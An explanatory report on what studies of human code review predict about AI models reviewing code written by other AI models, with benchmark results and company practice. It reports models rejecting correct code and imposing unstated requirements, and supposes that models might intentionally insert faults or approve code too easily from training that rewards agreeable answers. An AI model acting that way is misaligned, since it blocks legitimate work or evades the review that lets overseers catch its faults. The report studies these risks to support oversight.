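# What studies of human code review predict about AI models reviewing other AI models

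## How code review works and where AI models now take part

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program, usually before the change is merged. Software companies and open-source projects use it to catch faults the author overlooked. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how many faults reviewers find, which ones they miss, and how much the results depend on who reviews whose code.

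AI models now write a large share of the new code at the companies that develop them, and they also review code written by other models or by other copies of the same model. Research on human reviewers goes back half a century, while most experiments on AI reviewers of AI code date from 2026. The older research can therefore supply predictions where there are few experiments on AI reviewers, if we can tell which of its findings depend on the reviewer being human.

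### The path of a change

Suppose an online shop charges no postage on orders of €50 or more, and a programmer rewrites the code that applies this rule. She edits her own copy of the code, groups the edits into a *change* and submits it for review. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, calls such a change a *pull request*.

Reviewers see much the same thing in every modern tool. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, describe CodeFlow, the tool that Microsoft's developers used. The author packages the changed files, chooses the reviewers and writes a message explaining the change. Each reviewer then opens a window showing this message, the list of files, the status of the other reviewers and the *diff*, a view of the code with the altered lines highlighted. Reviewers attach comments to particular lines, the author replies underneath,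 and the tool saves the thread.

A code review tool shows the reviewer little beyond the changed lines and the author's description of them. The reviewer must already know the purpose of the change and the rest of the program it has to fit, or find them out. Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft developers review code and then interviewed them, and this was the difficulty that emerged most clearly. One senior developer said "understanding the reason of the change" was the hardest part of reviewing. Reviewers tried running the code or sending emails, and 20% to 40% of the time they went to talk to the author in person.

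A review ends in one of three decisions, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. A reviewer can *comment*, which leaves feedback without a verdict; *approve*, which signals that the change is ready to merge into the main program; or *request changes*, which flags problems the author should fix before merging. Whether a request for changes blocks the merge depends on the project's settings. If the project requires reviews, a request for changes from a reviewer with write access blocks the merge until that reviewer approves, according to a copy of GitHub's guidance on DagsHub. Owners and administrators can still merge a change that nobody has approved.

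Much of the classic research concerns a more formal procedure than today's code review. In 1976 Michael Fagan formalised the *inspection*, in which a group with set roles prepared separately and then went through the code line by line in a long meeting. Inspections found defects, but they were slow and hard to arrange. Bacchelli and Bird cite Lawrence Votta's estimate that scheduling alone wasted 20% of the time a traditional inspection took. The practice that replaced inspection is informal, routine and done through a tool. Results from inspections need some care when applied to modern review, even when the reviewers are human, because inspectors set aside time to prepare, while a present-day reviewer may open the diff between two other tasks. AI review has features of both practices. It uses the modern tools and needs no meeting, but a model can go through every line of every change without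 anyone having to schedule time for it.

### Kinds of defect and measures of success

Suppose the programmer in the example wrote "more than 50" where the rule calls for "50 or more". A customer whose basket comes to exactly €50 is now charged postage by mistake. This is a *functional defect*, a fault that makes the program behave wrongly. Suppose she also named the order total `t2` and left in a block of unused code. Customers will never notice, but the next programmer to work on the file will lose time over it. This is a *maintainability defect*, a fault that doesn't affect the program's behaviour but makes the code harder to understand or change.

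Reviewers can be busy suggesting improvements to working code while missing errors. Of the 873 Microsoft programmers who answered Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 44% gave finding errors as their first reason for reviewing. But in a sample of 570 review comments, only 14% were about errors, while 29% proposed improvements to code that already worked.

Measuring how well reviewers do requires knowing what there was to find, so experimenters usually plant defects and count how many the reviewers report. In a hypothetical experiment, a reviewer examines 100 changes, of which 80 are correct and 20 contain one planted functional defect each. She finds the planted defect in 12 of the 20 defective changes, rejects 3 over something harmless without noticing the defect, and approves the other 5. She also rejects 8 of the 80 correct changes.

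| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of existing defects that the reviewer finds | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| Miss rate | One minus recall | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| False acceptance | Share of defective changes that the reviewer approves | 5 of 20, or 25% |
| False rejection | Share of correct changes that the reviewer rejects | 8 of 80, or 10% |

The miss rate is higher than the false acceptance rate because the reviewer rejected three defective changes for the wrong reason. An experiment that records only verdicts would count those three as correct rejections, although the author might well fix the harmless point the reviewer raised and resubmit the change with the defect still in it. A false acceptance rate also means little without the false rejection rate, because a reviewer can eliminate one kind of error by approving everything or rejecting everything.

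In ordinary work nobody knows how many defects a change contains, so nobody can calculate recall. Companies therefore tend to publish other figures, such as the number of comments a reviewer makes or the share of them that developers accept. These figures don't measure how many defects the reviewer missed.

### AI models as authors and reviewers

In the AI version of the process, the author is usually an *agent*, a model running in software that lets it read files, edit them, run tests and submit a change. A second agent then examines the change. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a commercial service of that name, describes one such process. When a pull request opens, several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks each suspected problem against the code's actual behaviour to filter out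 false alarms. The service then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining problems by severity and posts comments on the lines concerned. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. By default, the service looks for functional defects and ignores formatting, which is nearly the reverse of the mix in the Microsoft comments.

A human reviewer can comment on a change, approve it or block it. This service only comments, though a team can write its own rule that stops a merge when the service reports a serious problem. Anthropic runs the same system on nearly all of its own pull requests, and its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes approval as "still a human call".

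One team at OpenAI has gone further. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product in which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line. In five months, a team that began with three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the code grew to roughly a million lines. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for further reviews and responds to their comments, repeating this until all the agent reviewers approve. It often merges the change itself. People may review a change but do not have to, and agents now do almost all of the reviewing. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce code far faster than people can read it, fixing mistakes later is more efficient than waiting. He adds that the same choice would be irresponsible where code arrives slowly. This was one team working on a new product, so its practice is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats the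 rest of its software.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most specific company-wide figure for AI authorship. As of May 2026, the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code being merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This figure counts lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leadership has put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures working time instead, and reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

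AI models review nearly all proposed code changes at both Anthropic and OpenAI. An automated Claude reviewer reads changes to Anthropic's codebase before they merge. Trębacz (2025), a researcher at OpenAI, reported in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a model was already reviewing every internal pull request there in late 2025. The practice is newer outside the AI labs, but Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, already found about 249,000 public pull requests with an AI author and at least one AI review.

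The main reason to use AI reviewers is the volume of code. Anthropic says that human review became a bottleneck as its engineers merged more code, and that reviewers were only skimming many pull requests. In a 2025 post, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues give another reason, which has no real counterpart in the older literature on review. Code-writing systems might introduce severe faults "whether accidentally or intentionally", so people cannot assume that the author is trustworthy. Review then serves to oversee the model as well as to check the quality of the code.

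It is harder to tell from the companies' numbers how well the AI reviewers perform. After Anthropic introduced its system, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Neither number measures recall, the share of actual defects that the system finds. The rise shows that changes now get more attention. The low error rate is encouraging, but it depends on engineers noticing and marking the wrong findings, and Trębacz found that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge a review comment on code that is not their own.

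Anthropic reviewed the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, its public service, and reported that automated review of every change would have stopped about a third of them before release. That is a substantial gain, because these bugs had all passed the checks in place at the time and were therefore a harder sample than the defects in an average change. But Anthropic presents them as mistakes by its human engineers. The result therefore shows a model catching what people overlooked, and does not establish whether it would catch what another model, or the same one, overlooked.

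### Products, models and model families

In the ​statement "one AI reviewed another", "AI" can refer to a product, a model or a model family. A *product* is what a developer installs or buys, such as Codex, Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot. A *model* is the trained neural network that the product uses. A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture, training data or lineage, as the successive Claude models do.

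One product may run several models, together or in succession. Lopopolo's team began its project with Codex running GPT-5, while OpenAI's *How Ramp engineers accelerate code review with Codex* (2026) describes the payments company Ramp reviewing code with Codex running GPT-5.5. Different products may also run the same model. A firm could buy its coding agent from one vendor and its review tool from another, believing that this made the review independent, when both tools used the same model.

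The number of products involved therefore doesn't show whether a review was independent. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb sort their pull requests into same-product and cross-product reviews, but they warn that these groups don't correspond to same-model and different-model reviews. Public records seldom show which model did the work. Their cross-product group also includes 117 pull requests in which both products came from one company, such as Google's Jules and Gemini Code Assist.

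The risk of shared mistakes depends on which models write and review the code. *Same-model review* means review by the model that wrote the code, even if a separate copy reviews it. OpenAI used same-model review in 2025, since the code generator and code reviewer that Trębacz described were both part of the same Codex model. *Cross-model review* means review by a different model, usually one from another developer. A newer model reviewing the code of an older one from the same family falls in between, because the two differ but may have learned from much of the same material.

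### Which human findings should carry over to models

Whether a finding about human reviewers should hold for AI reviewers depends on what causes it.

Reviewers miss some faults because of the task itself. The postage fault is hard to spot because "more than 50" looks natural, and only someone who knows the shop's rule can see that it is wrong. If the rule appears nowhere in the material under review, a model is no better able to spot the fault than a person. Findings about such causes should carry over to models, and there is some evidence that they do. Trębacz reports that OpenAI's reviewer did significantly better with access to the whole repository, the project's full store of code, than with the diff alone. Missing information may even hurt a model more than a person. A human reviewer can ask the author, but Lopopolo says that anything an agent cannot access while running "effectively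 doesn't exist", including decisions the team made in a chat thread.

Fatigue, workload and reluctance to criticise a senior colleague can also affect human reviewers. Models don't tire or have careers to protect, so findings that rest on these causes may not apply to them. Similar effects could still appear in models for other reasons. Anthropic's local review command has an effort setting, and at the low setting it reports only the findings it is most confident in. Limiting computing cost can therefore affect a model's review somewhat as a heavy workload affects a person's. Training that rewards agreeable answers could also lead a model to approve code too easily, even without social pressure. The human evidence gives no particular reason to expect these effects in models, and only experiments on models can show whether they occur.

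Shared training is a third kind of cause, and it may affect models more than people. Two programmers who learned from the same textbook may both forget the same special case, but they have since worked on different projects and encountered different bugs. Two copies of one model have the same parameters and the same training. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest that AI authors and reviewers may fail together when they rely on related models or training sources. They could not test this with their GitHub data because neither the models nor the true defects were known. They propose planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing the recall of same-model, related-model and independent reviewers.

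Applying the rule takes some judgement, since one finding can have several causes. Suppose human reviewers catch a smaller share of the defects in long changes than in short ones. A model should avoid this problem if the cause is that reviewers' attention fades after an hour, but should share it if the cause is that long changes have more interacting parts. Anthropic's system reports an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests of more than 1,000 changed lines and 0.5 in those under 50 lines, but longer changes presumably contain more defects, and the system assigns more agents to them. Testing whether its recall falls with length would require planting defects and holding the reviewing effort fixed.

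## Which defects human reviewers find and which they miss

Review tools record comments and edits, so researchers have been able to sort thousands of review findings by type. Fewer have counted the defects that reviewers missed. People sometimes mistake the share of each type among the findings for the rate at which reviewers miss defects.

### What reviewers' findings consist of

Most of what reviewers find has no effect on how the program behaves. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by groups of students. Mäntylä observed and recorded the company's review meetings and classified the issues reviewers raised. The students handed in written logs. The reviews found 388 defects at the company and 371 among the students. About 75% of these were maintainability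 defects, which the paper calls "evolvability defects". Excluding false alarms raises the share to 77% at the company and 85% among the students.

Untidy layout made up only about a tenth of these maintainability defects. The rest included uninformative names, incorrect comments, duplicated code and functions that belonged in another part of the program. Such defects make later changes more expensive. In one experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, adding a feature took 28% longer in the worse-structured of two programs that did the same thing.

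Functional defects were scarce partly because developers had tested their code before submitting it for review. Testing catches faults in behaviour, but it can't reveal misleading names in the code.

Code authors may ignore review comments, so Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, looked at how code changed between submission and acceptance. Of more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, they found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, which monitors software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules. Of more than 1,400 edits made during review, between 69% and 81% concerned maintainability, depending on the sample. This is close to the earlier result, although the programs and review procedures were different.

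Beller and colleagues also found that authors and reviewers dropped 7% to 35% of the comments without changing the code. Between 10% and 22% of the edits were not prompted by a comment. At ConQAT, authors made nearly all of these on their own initiative, and in both projects such edits appeared only where a reviewer had also asked for something. Sending code back may therefore prompt repairs that the reviewer never thought of.

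The functional defects that reviewers report tend to be small. Of the 78 comments about defects that Bacchelli and Bird found in their Microsoft sample, 65 concerned logic and only five concerned security. Most of the logic defects were simple slips, such as an unhandled corner case or operators applied in the wrong order. One interviewee complained that some reviewers "focus on formatting mistakes because they are easy".

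Bacchelli and Bird trace the pattern to reviewers' lack of understanding. A reviewer who barely follows the code can still object to a variable name, but the programmers they surveyed said that finding defects required a deeper understanding of the change than any other purpose of review.

Security defects are also rare among review findings in the open-source projects OpenStack and Qt. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) reports that they come up in less than 1% of code review there.

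### Why these shares don't give the miss rate

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reports that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft indicate a possible defect, while at least 50% concern maintainability. The paper is a short text to accompany a talk and gives no sample size, but these percentages would not justify its title even if the sample were very large.

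Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* argues that even if only a small share of review comments are about defects, those comments could still cover most of the defects in the code. It compares this to smoking, which causes more than 80% of lung cancer cases even though only about 15% of smokers get lung cancer.

Let *F* be the number of functional defects that reviewers report, *M* the number of their other comments, and *N* the number of functional defects in the code. The share of comments about defects is *F*/(*F* + *M*), which doesn't depend on *N*, while recall is *F*/*N*.

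Suppose reviewers write 100 comments, of which 15 correctly identify functional defects. If the code contained 20 such defects, recall is 75%. If it contained 150, recall is 10%. In both cases, the share of comments that identify functional defects is 15%. That share can also change while recall stays the same. If the team installs a tool that fixes layout automatically, and 40 layout comments disappear as a result, the share rises from 15% to 25% although the reviewers find the same defects.

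Entropic Thoughts adds that if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half would have included a comment about a defect. That estimate is slightly too high, though the objection to the title still holds. If 15% of comments are about defects, four comments per review give an average of 0.6 defect comments, but some reviews would have two or more. If defect comments were distributed at random, about 48% of reviews would have at least one.

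Czerwonka and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that reviews often don't find functional problems serious enough to block a change. That claim is about what a company gets for its reviewers' time, and the mix of comments reviewers leave is relevant to it. Even a perfect reviewer will find few such problems if a team's changes seldom contain them.

Refuting the title doesn't show that reviewers find most defects. Entropic Thoughts cites a detection rate of about 60%, as do Mäntylä and Lassenius, each from a work co-written by the software engineer Barry Boehm. In most of the experiments below, reviewers found a smaller share.

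### Experiments that count misses

In studies where researchers know which defects the code contains, reviewers typically miss many of them. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978), Glenford Myers asked 59 experienced professionals to find the faults in a program that arranged text into lines. The program had only 63 statements but contained 15 known faults.

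*Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) describes an experiment by Myers in which nine teams of three read code separately and then met for up to 90 minutes to collect what they had found. The other 32 participants tested the program by running it. Neither approach found significantly more faults than the other, and on average participants found only a third of the faults. They concentrated on ordinary inputs, largely ignored unusual ones, and overlooked many failures visible in the program's output. Results varied enormously between individuals. Myers got the best results for the cost from pairs who tested independently and then pooled their findings.

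Lott and Rombach summarise two similar experiments in which participants found about half of the possible failures. Hetzel's 39 participants (1976) did worse when they read the code than when they ran it, while Basili and Selby's 32 professionals (1987) did better. In both experiments, the readers worked out what each part of the program did, combined the parts into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. Few reviewers today are so methodical. The programs were short and the readers had the specification, so missing context can't explain all the defects that people overlook.

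In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) came closer to present-day practice by asking 92 developers to review changes to a small open-source project in a browser tool resembling GitHub's. Each change included *production code*, which does the program's work, and *test code*, which checks that the production code behaves correctly. The researchers had planted most of the defects and told participants to look for both functional and maintainability defects. Some reviews began with the test code, some began with the production code, and others showed only the production code.

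| Average share of defects found | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional, in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Functional, in test code | 40% | 17% | not shown |
| Maintainability, in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Maintainability, in test code | 18% | 13% | not shown |

Reviewers who started with the tests found more than twice the share of functional defects in the tests, but less than half the share of maintainability defects in the production code. The other differences were not statistically significant. Reviews took five and a half to seven minutes on average, with no significant difference between the arrangements. Reviewers probably examined whatever they saw first more carefully and had less attention left for the rest.

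The experiment also shows that the mix of defects reviewers report can be misleading about which kinds they detect best. Ordinary reviews produce about three maintainability findings for every functional one, yet in the production code these reviewers found a smaller share of the planted maintainability defects than of the functional ones. The two changes contained only five maintainability defects in total, so the exact percentages mean little. But the contrast makes sense, because a reviewer can suggest many improvements to nearly any code and still overlook the particular weaknesses that an experimenter planted.

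In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues compared two security flaws that both occur when a program accepts what a user types without checking it. Participants reviewed a change to a system for managing employees' holidays.

Eighty of the reviewers saw a change that allowed *SQL injection*, an attack in which someone types part of a database command into an input field and the program executes it. The other 66 saw a change that let employees buy extra days off but never checked that the number of days was positive. An employee who entered a negative number would receive money instead of paying it.

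The participants didn't know at first that the study was about security. After the first review, the researchers told them the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Outcome | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked quantity (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
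| Missed both times | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Textbooks teach SQL injection, and it looks much the same everywhere, as a database command with the user's text pasted into it. Participants who found it often said it was common and easy to notice. The unchecked quantity takes no more security expertise to understand, but nothing about the code looks dangerous, so the reviewer has to think of entering a negative number.

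The warning helped with both flaws, but much more with SQL injection. Of the 28 reviewers who had missed the injection, 13 found it after the warning, and the usual explanation was that they had needed a reminder to think about security. Only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity then found it. Eight explanations for missing it were that the participant had mistaken another planted bug for the vulnerability.

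This experiment can't fully separate the effect of the warning from the effect of a second look, because nobody reviewed the code again without a warning. But a second look alone didn't help participants find the other planted bug, a mishandled corner case that 76 of the 146 participants (52%) had found in the first review. Nobody found it on the second look, when they were searching for a security flaw.

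### Misses in working projects

Reviewers in an experiment don't know the program and lose nothing if they miss a bug. Studies of real projects avoid these problems, but researchers have to infer what reviewers missed from bugs found later.

In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues examined 28,127 reviews of changes accepted in 2013 at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. By their count, 54% of the reviews missed at least one bug. To trace a bug to its source, they used an algorithm that takes the lines removed or rewritten by a later fix and finds the earlier change that last touched them. The algorithm attributes the bug to that change, unless the change was made after someone reported the bug.

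The method is prone to both overcounting and undercounting bug-introducing changes. Mozilla's records didn't separate bugs from requests for new features, so Kononenko and colleagues treated every change as a bug fix. The algorithm could therefore flag sound code as buggy merely because someone later extended it. In a manual check, 9% of its matches came from edits to formatting, comments or blank lines. It also missed any bug still unfixed six months after the period ended. Earlier studies had estimated that 30% and 42% of changes at Mozilla introduced bugs, and estimates for various projects ranged from 10% to 74%.

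The 54% figure counts reviews, not bugs, so even if it is accurate, it is not a miss rate in the sense used here. A review that caught nine of the ten bugs in a change would still count toward the 54%.

Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers at Mozilla missed bugs more often when a change was larger or touched more files, when the reviewer had less experience or a longer queue of waiting reviews, and when fewer people joined the discussion. A larger change gives its author more chances to introduce a bug, so the link with size doesn't prove that reviewers were less thorough. The statistical models, which included these and other factors, explained only 12% to 17% of the variation. Whether a bug gets through therefore depends largely on factors the study couldn't measure.

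*Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) classifies 187 bugs that people reported after 28 open-source projects had merged the changes containing them. About 51% were *semantic* bugs, in which the program does something other than what its author intended. Over a third of these were errors in handling exceptions, the unexpected events that interrupt a program. Another 15.5% of the bugs affected the *build*, the process that turns source code into a program that can run. Faulty checks made up 9%, and nearly half of those were missing *null checks*, which test whether a value exists before the program uses it.

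These percentages have the same limitation as the shares of comments. Semantic bugs may be the type missed most often only because programmers write more of them. Finding out which types are harder to spot requires comparing the defects reviewers missed with those they caught.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares security defects that reviewers caught with ones they missed in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. It is a *case-control study*, a design from medicine that compares two groups with different outcomes. The researchers searched 404,878 reviews by keyword, checked the results by hand and identified 516 reviews that had caught a security defect. They took 239 security defects that had escaped review from the project's bug records.

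The two groups come from separate searches, and neither includes flaws that nobody has discovered, so 516 out of 755 is not the share of defects that reviewers caught. But comparing the groups does show that reviewers usually caught defects they could recognise from a few lines of code. They tended to miss those they could have found only by running the program or knowing a good deal about the code around the change.

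### Easy and hard defects

Reviewers most easily find defects that have a familiar form and lie entirely within the lines on the screen. SQL injection is the clearest example, and the simple logic errors in the Microsoft comments are similar. Even so, about a third of reviewers missed the injection at first, and nearly half missed the corner case. Reviewers can also judge names and code comments without knowing exactly what the program should do, which helps explain why complaints about poor ones fill so many reviews, even though any particular one may go unnoticed.

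Defects that appear only with an unusual input are much harder to find because the reviewer has to think of that input. This would explain why the warning helped so little with the unchecked quantity, since a reviewer who knows that a flaw exists may still not think to try a negative number. The professionals in Myers's study had the same difficulty with a program that fit on two pages.

Missing code is probably hard to notice for a related reason. A diff can't show a null check or an exception handler that the author never wrote. The evidence is only suggestive. Both omissions are common among the bugs that escape review, but Mäntylä and Lassenius's reviewers did report missing checks, and no study in this group measured how many missing checks reviewers overlooked.

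Other defects can't be seen in the diff because they depend on something outside it. A line may be correct in itself but break an assumption in another file or contradict a business rule, like the one about free postage. Reading the same lines more carefully won't give the reviewer the missing information. The Chromium OS results fit this explanation, as does the difficulty Microsoft's developers had in understanding the reason for a change.

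Some faults show only when the program runs, because they depend on the machine, the configuration or the version of a library. Mäntylä and Lassenius found no such defects in the reviews they studied and thought reviewers very unlikely to detect them by reading code. The missed bugs also included build failures, which supports this view.

Reviewers can evidently find timing faults by reading code, though the share they miss is unknown. These faults occur when two parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. In OpenStack and Qt, *race conditions*, a common kind of timing fault, were among the three types of security defect that reviewers identified most often. Mäntylä and Lassenius found no timing faults, but the code in the reviews they studied had no parts that ran in parallel.

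Finally, a defect of any kind becomes harder to find when the reviewer is looking for something else. This happens because reviewers have limited attention to divide, so instructions can change what they find. After a security warning, reviewers found nearly half of the SQL injections they had missed. Reviewers who were shown the tests first found more of the defects in the tests but fewer of the maintainability defects in the production code.

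## Which defects AI reviewers find and which they miss

If models, like people, miss defects when they lack information, AI reviewers should do well on defects visible in the code they read and badly on defects that depend on another file, a business rule or the machine that runs the program. They should differ from people mainly on tedious checks, such as how a function handles zero, a negative number or an empty list. People lose patience with these checks, but a model can do them for every function.

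### Short programs with a full specification

Review is easiest when the program is short and comes with a complete statement of what it should do. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) tested the November 2026 versions of six models on such programs: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash.

The programs came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, three public collections of programming exercises, and from Java translations of the HumanEval exercises. Each exercise has a written requirement, a correct program and at least one program with a planted defect. Without running the program, the models had to decide whether it met its requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. The fullest prompt also asked the model to explain any "no" and supply a corrected program.

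When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the defective programs and wrongly rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain and fix, those rates were 0.8% and 5.9%.

When the models rejected a defective program, their explanations identified the planted defect 99.5% of the time, as judged by other models. In one case, a function to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers kept calling itself with the same arguments. Claude Haiku traced the calls for 35 and 21, showed where they began to repeat, and corrected the order of the arguments.

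When the reviewer correctly rejected a program, its proposed fix passed the exercise's tests 93.1% of the time. The rate was 85.1% on the two most thorough test sets, which is probably a better guide because some MBPP exercises have only three tests. Fixes were riskier when the program was already correct, and 35 of 121 such fixes broke the program or did not run.

Farrag also tried showing the models the program's output for the examples in its requirement. This lowered the false rejection rate by 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The examples mostly cover ordinary inputs, while the models' objections were often about unusual ones, so the outputs seldom addressed those objections.

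Letting the reviewer run code didn't solve the problem either. In a smaller trial, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, accepted none of 157 defective programs but rejected 26 of 143 that were labeled correct in the benchmark. The agent issued commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. Running the fix tests whether it works, but doesn't confirm that the original program had the alleged fault.

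### How faulty labels inflated the false rejection rate

Farrag's study replicates *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which had much more worrying results. Jin and Chen gave the Python exercises to five older models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. By Farrag's averages, these models rejected 41.9% of the programs labelled correct when they gave only a verdict, and 60.7% when they also had to explain it and fix the code. With the fuller prompt, GPT-4o rejected 87.9% of the MBPP programs labelled correct.

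Jin and Chen concluded that models systematically reject correct code. In nearly half of the explanations for these rejections, the model claimed that the program had a logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it. In another 14%, the model imposed an unstated requirement.

That conclusion depends on the benchmark's labels, which mark each program as correct or defective. Farrag found that the released tests for MBPP were inside a function that was never called. Every MBPP program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 of the defective ones, so the tests could not have exposed a wrong label. The 533 pairs of correct and defective MBPP programs also covered only 91 different exercises. Eight faulty programs labelled correct appeared a total of 46 times, so a model that rightly rejected one could be marked wrong several times.

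After removing the wrong labels that stronger tests exposed, Farrag checked the disputed programs against their written requirements and found defects in 79 more programs labelled correct. One exercise asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labelled correct returned 6, but the factorial of 6 is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A model that rejected this program was right, but the benchmark counted this as a false rejection.

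One systematic check of rejected programs confirmed 39 new defects. In 29 of these cases, a model that rejected the program had identified the defect.

When they had to explain and fix, Farrag's six models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct under Jin and Chen's original scoring. The rate fell to 16.0% after the first audit and 5.9% after the check against the requirements. The samples differ a little, partly because the later figures include Java, but wrong labels evidently made current models look about three times as prone to false rejection as they are. The corrected rate may be slightly too low because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected.

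Both figures use the same labels, so labelling errors can't explain the drop from 60.7% to 20.3%. Newer models and different settings must account for it. Even if a fifth of the programs labelled correct were defective and the older models rejected all of them, those models would still have rejected about half of the rest. Jin and Chen's models did reject far too much correct code, though the published figures overstate how much.

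### What 100 reviews would produce

Suppose programmers submit 100 short programs, of which 10 are defective. A reviewer that gives only a verdict rejects 99.0% of the defective programs (9.9) and 3.7% of the other 90 (3.3). The second column shows the same calculation for the fuller prompt.

| Per 100 programs, 10 of them defective | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Defective programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
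| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 25% | 35% |
| Fixes to defective programs that pass the tests | none | 9.2 |

The fuller prompt produces two extra false alarms but also nine working repairs. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a developer reads the results, but not if an automatic gate uses only the verdict.

The share of mistaken rejections depends on how many programs are defective. With the fuller prompt, it falls to 12% when 30 in 100 programs are defective, but it would be 85% if only one in 100 were. A reviewer with the same error rates can therefore seem less reliable to a team with more careful authors.

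### Real changes in whole repositories

AI reviewers miss far more defects when they review real pull requests. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found afterwards.

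Each model worked as an agent with a copy of the repository as it stood at the time. It could search the files and run code, and nobody told it that the change contained a bug. It then listed its findings in order of severity. The table shows how often the known bug was among the first five.

| Model | Bugs that people found before merging | Bugs that people found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
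| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

Every model did worse on the bugs that had escaped human review, so human and AI reviewers find some of the same bugs hard. Claude Opus 5 still found nearly two thirds of the escaped bugs. The best average detection rate across both groups of bugs rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, and models released since may do better.

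A second benchmark gives a much lower figure. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B on 174 pull requests that had introduced bugs into 11 Python projects. The best systems found about 33% of the bugs, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%.

The two results are compatible. CR-Bench-v2 uses older models and only bugs that someone reported after the change was merged. Both studies tested GPT-5 mini, and its best recall in CR-Bench-v2 was 33.7%, close to its 33.4% on the comparable bugs in the table.

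Neither benchmark includes changes known to be free of bugs, so neither gives a false rejection rate. Pereira and colleagues instead had models judge whether each comment was useful, even if it was unrelated to the known bug. The models rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, although it found few of the known bugs.

A related task provides firmer evidence on false alarms. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to search whole repositories for bugs, without pointing them to any particular change. A panel of judging models then tried to demonstrate a sample of the reported bugs by running the code, and confirmed about 85% of them. The confirmed share was 64–73% for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, and 89–95% for the other six models in the sample.

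### Why recall falls on real changes

A reviewer of a short exercise has the entire program and a precise requirement. The changes that Yang and colleagues collected had a median of 189 changed lines, and the code author's description may not include every rule the code must follow. Experimenters also planted the defects in the exercises, while real bugs have already survived the code author's own checks.

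Missing information accounts for part of the difference. Yang and colleagues found that the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times higher if it was visible in the diff, after adjusting for the size of the change and other factors. A reviewer with a 50% chance of finding a hidden bug would have about a 72% chance of finding a visible one.

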